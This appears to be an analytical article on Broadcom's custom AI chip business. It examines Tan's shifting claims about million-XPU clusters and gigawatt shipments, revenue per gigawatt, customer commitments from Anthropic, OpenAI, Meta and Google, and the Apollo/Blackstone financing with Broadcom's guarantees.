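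Arya asked in September how much choice Anthropic and OpenAI have over their chips, since they often depend on cloud companies, and sometimes on businesses linked to Nvidia, for buildings and power. Tan conceded that this was true in the short term but said both will run their own data centres in the long term, as the hyperscalers do.

Anthropic may also find it easier to leave than the other large customers would. In December 2025, Tan said that designing a custom chip is a commitment of many years, while moving from GPUs to TPUs is "a transactional move". He was explaining why TPU sales would not stop other companies from developing their own chips, but a TPU customer such as Anthropic could presumably also move back to GPUs. Anthropic depends on the same line of chips as Google, so a delay to one generation of TPU could hold up sales to both.

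Customers might also stop using Broadcom and do more of the work themselves. Under this arrangement, which the industry calls customer-owned tooling, the customer completes the chip design and deals directly with the manufacturer, so it avoids paying the design partner's profit margin. Tan called the idea "an overblown hypothesis". He argued that chip technology keeps changing and AI developers have to keep up with Nvidia's GPUs while also competing on models, so they have better uses for their engineers. Tan has an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible for a company like OpenAI, which has only just received its first chip. It is weaker for Google, which has been developing TPUs for about ten years and can afford a large chip team.

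Google already has another TPU supplier, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, which is working on a chip called 8t while Broadcom works on one called 8i. Tan said in September that Broadcom's chip was shipping first even though MediaTek's project had started earlier, and cited this as proof of how hard the work is. Morningstar's research note *Broadcom* reported that worries about competition for the TPU had hurt the share price, but described Broadcom's position at Google as sound.

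The April agreement gives Broadcom some protection, but Tan described Google's commitment as an amount of money, not a share of its chips, and said he fully expected Google to have "some diversity of sources". Broadcom's sales to Google could therefore keep rising while rivals supply a growing share of Google's TPUs.

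## Claims about cluster sizes and gigawatts

Broadcom's executives have also described future demand in physical units, first as the number of chips in a cluster and later as gigawatts (GW) of power. These units reflect computing capacity more directly than dollars do, but they are harder to check because Broadcom does not regularly report how many chips or gigawatts it has shipped.

### A million XPUs on one network

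In December 2024 Tan said he believed that each of Broadcom's three XPU customers planned to deploy a cluster of one million XPUs "across a single fabric" in 2027. A fabric is the web of switches and cables that joins the chips in a cluster. Any chip on a fabric can exchange data with any other, so a company can train a single model on all one million. Chips on separate networks could still answer users' queries, but they would struggle to train one model together.

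Tan described clusters growing from 10,000 chips to 100,000, then 500,000 and a million. He called it "a whole new game in terms of architecture", according to MarketBeat. Linking chips tightly inside a rack is called scaling up, and linking racks to one another is called scaling out.

Scaling out gets harder partly because a switch has a limited number of ports. In a standard two-tier network, each lower switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links to the upper switches. With k ports per switch, the network can connect up to k²/2 accelerators at full speed. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch carries 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 512 ports of 200 gigabits each, which gives a limit of about 131,000 accelerators. That fits Tan's statement, quoted in CRN's *AI Semiconductors, VMware Driving Broadcom To New Heights*, that Tomahawk 6 can link more than 100,000 accelerators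 in two tiers instead of three. At that link speed, a million accelerators need a third tier, which raises the limit to k³/4, or about 34 million, but adds switches, power use and delay.

A single fabric can span more than one building. In September 2025 Tan presented a router, Jericho 4, for clusters of more than 200,000 nodes spread over several data centres. He also said that customers were running into difficulties beyond 100,000 nodes, according to AllMind's *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call*. A million was about ten times that number.

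Tan's date for million-XPU clusters was imprecise from the start. In the same call where he named 2027, he told Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley that customers would grow from 100,000 XPUs to a million over the next three or four years, which could mean late 2028. In March 2025 he said the three customers were racing towards million-XPU clusters "by the end of" 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

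Tan made a bigger change in June 2025, when he said he "eventually" expected at least three customers to deploy clusters of a million accelerators each in 2027, with custom XPUs making up "a significant percentage" of them, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The rest could be GPUs, for which Broadcom might supply only the network. His prepared remarks also no longer specified a single fabric for these clusters.

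In September 2025 Ben Reitzes of Melius asked whether the goal of a million units still held for all seven of Broadcom's customers and prospects. Tan said it held for four: the original three and the new customer he later identified as Anthropic. By June 2026 he was describing customers' plans in gigawatts and didn't mention million-chip clusters.

### The $60 billion to $90 billion market

Tan estimated that the three plans for million-XPU clusters would give suppliers a SAM of $60 billion to $90 billion in fiscal 2027. If that covered exactly three complete clusters, each would cost $20 billion to $30 billion, or $20,000 to $30,000 per XPU including its share of the network. Subtracting the 15% to 20% that Tan suggested for networking leaves about $16,000 to $25,500 for the XPU. The real price could be quite different, since customers would probably spread their purchases over more than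 one fiscal year.

Some coverage reported the market estimate as a revenue forecast. Channel Dive wrote in December 2025 that Broadcom expected the three hyperscalers to generate $60 billion to $90 billion of annual chip revenue by 2027. Tan had said only that Broadcom was well placed to win a leading share of that market.

Tan reaffirmed the range in March 2025 and said that it excluded four further companies then developing XPUs with Broadcom. In June, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked whether growing demand for inference (running finished models for users) had raised the range. Tan replied, "I'm not playing a SAM game here," and declined to update it.

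Broadcom's own outlook for fiscal 2027 now exceeds this range, but much of it comes from Anthropic, which was not one of the three customers. The company has therefore not necessarily won the whole market Tan described.

### From chips to gigawatts

When Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, it said that a full pod of 9,216 chips draws nearly 10 megawatts, which allows a rough conversion between chip counts and gigawatts. Each chip draws about 1.1 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so a million Ironwood chips would draw about 1.1 GW. Cooling and power losses in the building could add perhaps a fifth. Anthropic's October 2025 announcement is consistent with this estimate. The company planned to use up to a million TPUs and expected well over 1 GW of capacity to come online in 2026.

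On the same conversion, three clusters of one million XPUs each would need a little over 3 GW. In March 2026 Broadcom said it would ship close to 10 GW in 2027. In June, according to MarketBeat, Tan told Rasgon that "nothing has changed", with more of the shipments in the second half of the year. At Ironwood's power draw, 10 GW is about nine million chips. The actual number would be lower because each new generation of chip draws more power.

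In September Rasgon added up Tan's statements about individual customers and got roughly 10 GW for 2027 and 20 GW for 2028. Tan agreed with the sum but said it was not a shipment forecast. He described the combined 30 GW as what his six customers would take if their sites were ready and Broadcom could supply the chips. He expected "somewhat less" to go into production in the two fiscal years and offered the $350 billion revenue outlook as the better guide.

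The change to gigawatts also dropped the original claim's reference to a single network. A customer could install 5 GW at a dozen separate sites, so the gigawatt figures don't show whether anyone will connect a million chips to one network. A gigawatt also isn't a fixed amount of computing, since newer chips usually do more work per watt.

### Commitments by customer

| Customer | Late 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
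|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | dollar orders only | over 1 GW in 2026; 5 GW more, beginning in 2027 | 1 GW in 2026; 5 GW more in 2027; 10 GW more in 2028 |
| OpenAI | 10 GW, mainly 2027–2029 | 1.3 GW in 2027, as part of 10 GW by 2029 | 1.3 GW in 2027; over 5 GW in 2028 |
| Meta | – | 3 GW by the end of 2028 | 3 GW through 2028 |
| Google | – | "very substantial" dollar amount | tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year |
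| All six XPU customers | – | about 10 GW in 2027 | about 10 GW in 2027 and 20 GW in 2028 |

OpenAI's 10 GW has been the most widely reported of these figures and is among the least firm. OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would design the chips and Broadcom would develop and deploy them from the second half of 2026. RTÉ compared the planned power use to that of more than eight million US households. Tan played the agreement down on the December call. VectorShift's *2025 q4 summary* describes the agreement as an "alignment" for 2027 to 2029, and Dolphin Research calls it directional. In June 2026 Tan said that OpenAI had contractually committed to deploy 1.3 GW in 2027, or 13% of the 10 GW.

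Meta had ordered 1 GW of its 3 GW by June, with delivery starting in the second half of 2027. Anthropic signed an agreement in April for access to its 5 GW. Tan claimed only a "clear line of sight" to the 10 GW that Anthropic might add in 2028, and he used much the same phrase for OpenAI's 5 GW that year.

The amounts that Broadcom has tied to a contract, an agreement or an order add up to 7.3 GW for 2027 and 2028 (5 for Anthropic, 1.3 for OpenAI and 1 for Meta), about a quarter of the 30 GW. The true share is higher, because Google has made a large commitment in dollars and the two unnamed customers have placed orders, but Broadcom has not given a gigawatt figure for any of them.

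Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 21.3 GW of the 30 GW and Meta for up to 3 GW, leaving about 5.7 GW for Google and the two unnamed customers. At the $11.5 billion per gigawatt that the outlook implies, this is worth about $33 billion a year. Tan's "multi-tens of billions" a year from Google would make up most or all of that, so the two sets of figures are roughly compatible.

### Dollars per gigawatt

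The gigawatt figures are harder to reconcile with Broadcom's total revenue outlook. In June, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen reminded Tan that Broadcom had previously cited $15 billion to $20 billion of revenue per gigawatt. At that rate, 10 GW would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. The current outlook for fiscal 2027 works out to only $11.5 billion per gigawatt. The 2028 figures, $230 billion and 20 GW, give the same result.

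In June, Tan told Reitzes that dollars per gigawatt were "relatively stable", because newer chips cost more but also draw more power, so fewer of them fit in a gigawatt. But later on the same call, he told Buchalter that Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would rise with each generation of chip. In the September outlook, that figure is flat from 2027 to 2028 and well below the earlier range.

One explanation is that Broadcom expects to ship far less than 30 GW. At the old rate, $345 billion pays for only 17 to 23 GW, so 7 to 13 GW would have to ship after fiscal 2028. That is a large shortfall to call "somewhat less", as Tan does, though he also describes the outlook as conservative.

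Broadcom's fiscal year ends two months before the calendar year, which could explain a little of the gap. If revenue is doubling every 12 months, calendar-year revenue would be about 12% higher than fiscal-year revenue, or $129 billion. That would raise the figure only to $12.9 billion per gigawatt, and Tan said in September that he was talking about fiscal years.

If the gigawatts measure deployed capacity, the delay between shipping chips and switching them on would make the gap larger. When sales are growing, Broadcom ships more chips in a year than customers start up, so revenue per deployed gigawatt should look too high.

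Networking for other companies' GPU clusters also widens the gap, because it adds to AI revenue without adding to the XPU gigawatts. If networking is 30% of AI revenue, the share Tan called normal in June, but 15% to 20% of spending in XPU clusters, XPU clusters would bring Broadcom only about $10 billion per gigawatt.

A more promising explanation is Broadcom's switch from selling racks to selling only chips. Anthropic's $21 billion of orders were for racks due by the end of 2026, and Tan puts Anthropic's deployment that year at about 1 GW. If the orders and the deployment are the same hardware, racks brought in roughly $20 billion per gigawatt, at the top of the old range. If chips made up about 55% of a rack's price, which is plausible, selling only chips would reduce revenue to $11.5 billion per gigawatt. Tan has not given this explanation, however, and revenue per gigawatt also varies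 between customers' designs.

In September Rasgon calculated $11 billion to $12 billion for Broadcom and compared it with about $40 billion for a competitor. Statementdog's transcript puts the competitor's figure in brackets to mark it as uncertain. Tan took the difference as proof that XPUs cost less than half as much as GPUs. If the competitor's figure covers whole systems and Broadcom's covers only its own chips, the comparison greatly overstates the saving.

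Broadcom has not explained what its figures include, so any single conversion rate is unreliable. Its outlook for the two years could represent between about 17 GW and 30 GW.

### Why shipped chips may not be running

A chip that Broadcom has delivered still needs a finished building, a power connection, cooling and the rest of the server. Tan said in September that before setting its 2028 outlook, Broadcom had checked which customer sites would be available. CRN reported that memory shortages can also delay customers who already have their XPUs.

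The lag between delivery and operation matters more when shipments are growing quickly. If AI revenue grows by the same percentage each quarter to reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027, the last quarter will account for about 29% of the year's total. With a three-month lag, the hardware delivered in that quarter would not start operating until fiscal 2028. The share would be higher if shipments come mostly late in the year, as Tan expects.

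Readers can check some of this against sources outside Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the power capacity of large AI data centres as they are built. These estimates can help show whether there are enough sites for 10 GW of new XPUs, but images of cooling equipment don't show whose chips are inside. Estimates of how many TPUs exist are a weaker check if they start from Broadcom's revenue, because any uncertainty in the revenue figure carries over.

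Customers' announcements are useful for confirming that a deal exists, but not for adding up future capacity. The week before OpenAI announced its 10 GW deal with Broadcom, it announced a 6 GW deal with AMD, another chip designer. Both deals need buildings and electricity, and if those run short, OpenAI may have to choose between the deals.

### The Apollo and Blackstone financing

Anthropic and OpenAI also need money to pay for these deployments. In June 2026 Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide the two companies with more than 20 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2028. That would cover nearly all of the deployments Tan gave for them from 2026 to 2028, which add up to about 22 GW.

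Outside investors decide for themselves whether each deal is sound and supply the money for the hardware, which the AI company can then use without paying the full price upfront. Broadcom does not make the loan, but it may guarantee part of the equipment's "residual value", meaning what the equipment is still worth at a later date. If the chips are then worth less than the guaranteed amount, Broadcom must cover some of the investors' loss.

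The first tranche, $35 billion for 1 GW for Anthropic, closed in June. Thuener, the chief financial officer, described Broadcom's guarantees as "modest" and low-risk. But on the same call, Jack Adair of Melius said that Broadcom's latest quarterly filing put its maximum exposure on this tranche at about $29 billion, and Thuener confirmed that the numbers he had cited still held. That is 83% of the tranche and more than the $24 billion of cash Broadcom held in August, though the expected loss may be small. Adair asked whether each further gigawatt would bring a similar exposure. Thuener said terms would vary by deal and gave no overall limit.

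An order is good evidence of demand when the customer risks its own money. If the supplier agrees to bear part of any loss, the customer can afford to order more, and investors have less reason to question whether the customer will need the capacity. This affects most of Broadcom's outlook because Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 6 of the 10 GW planned for 2027 and 15 of the 20 GW for 2028.

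Broadcom responds that demand already exists and that Anthropic and OpenAI merely lack the cash to pay up front. Thuener said the platform would be used where demand was "already locked in". Tan compared the two companies to geniuses in a remote place who need help to get to college, and said each gigawatt could bring the companies $30 billion in annual revenue.

If a gigawatt does bring in $30 billion a year, it would bring in more than the $35 billion first tranche within about 14 months. But the $30 billion is revenue before the cost of electricity, staff and developing new models, and Tan presented it as something the companies could achieve. It also depends on customers buying the output of many more gigawatts at similar prices. The orders are still good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI want the capacity, but weaker evidence that they can pay for it.
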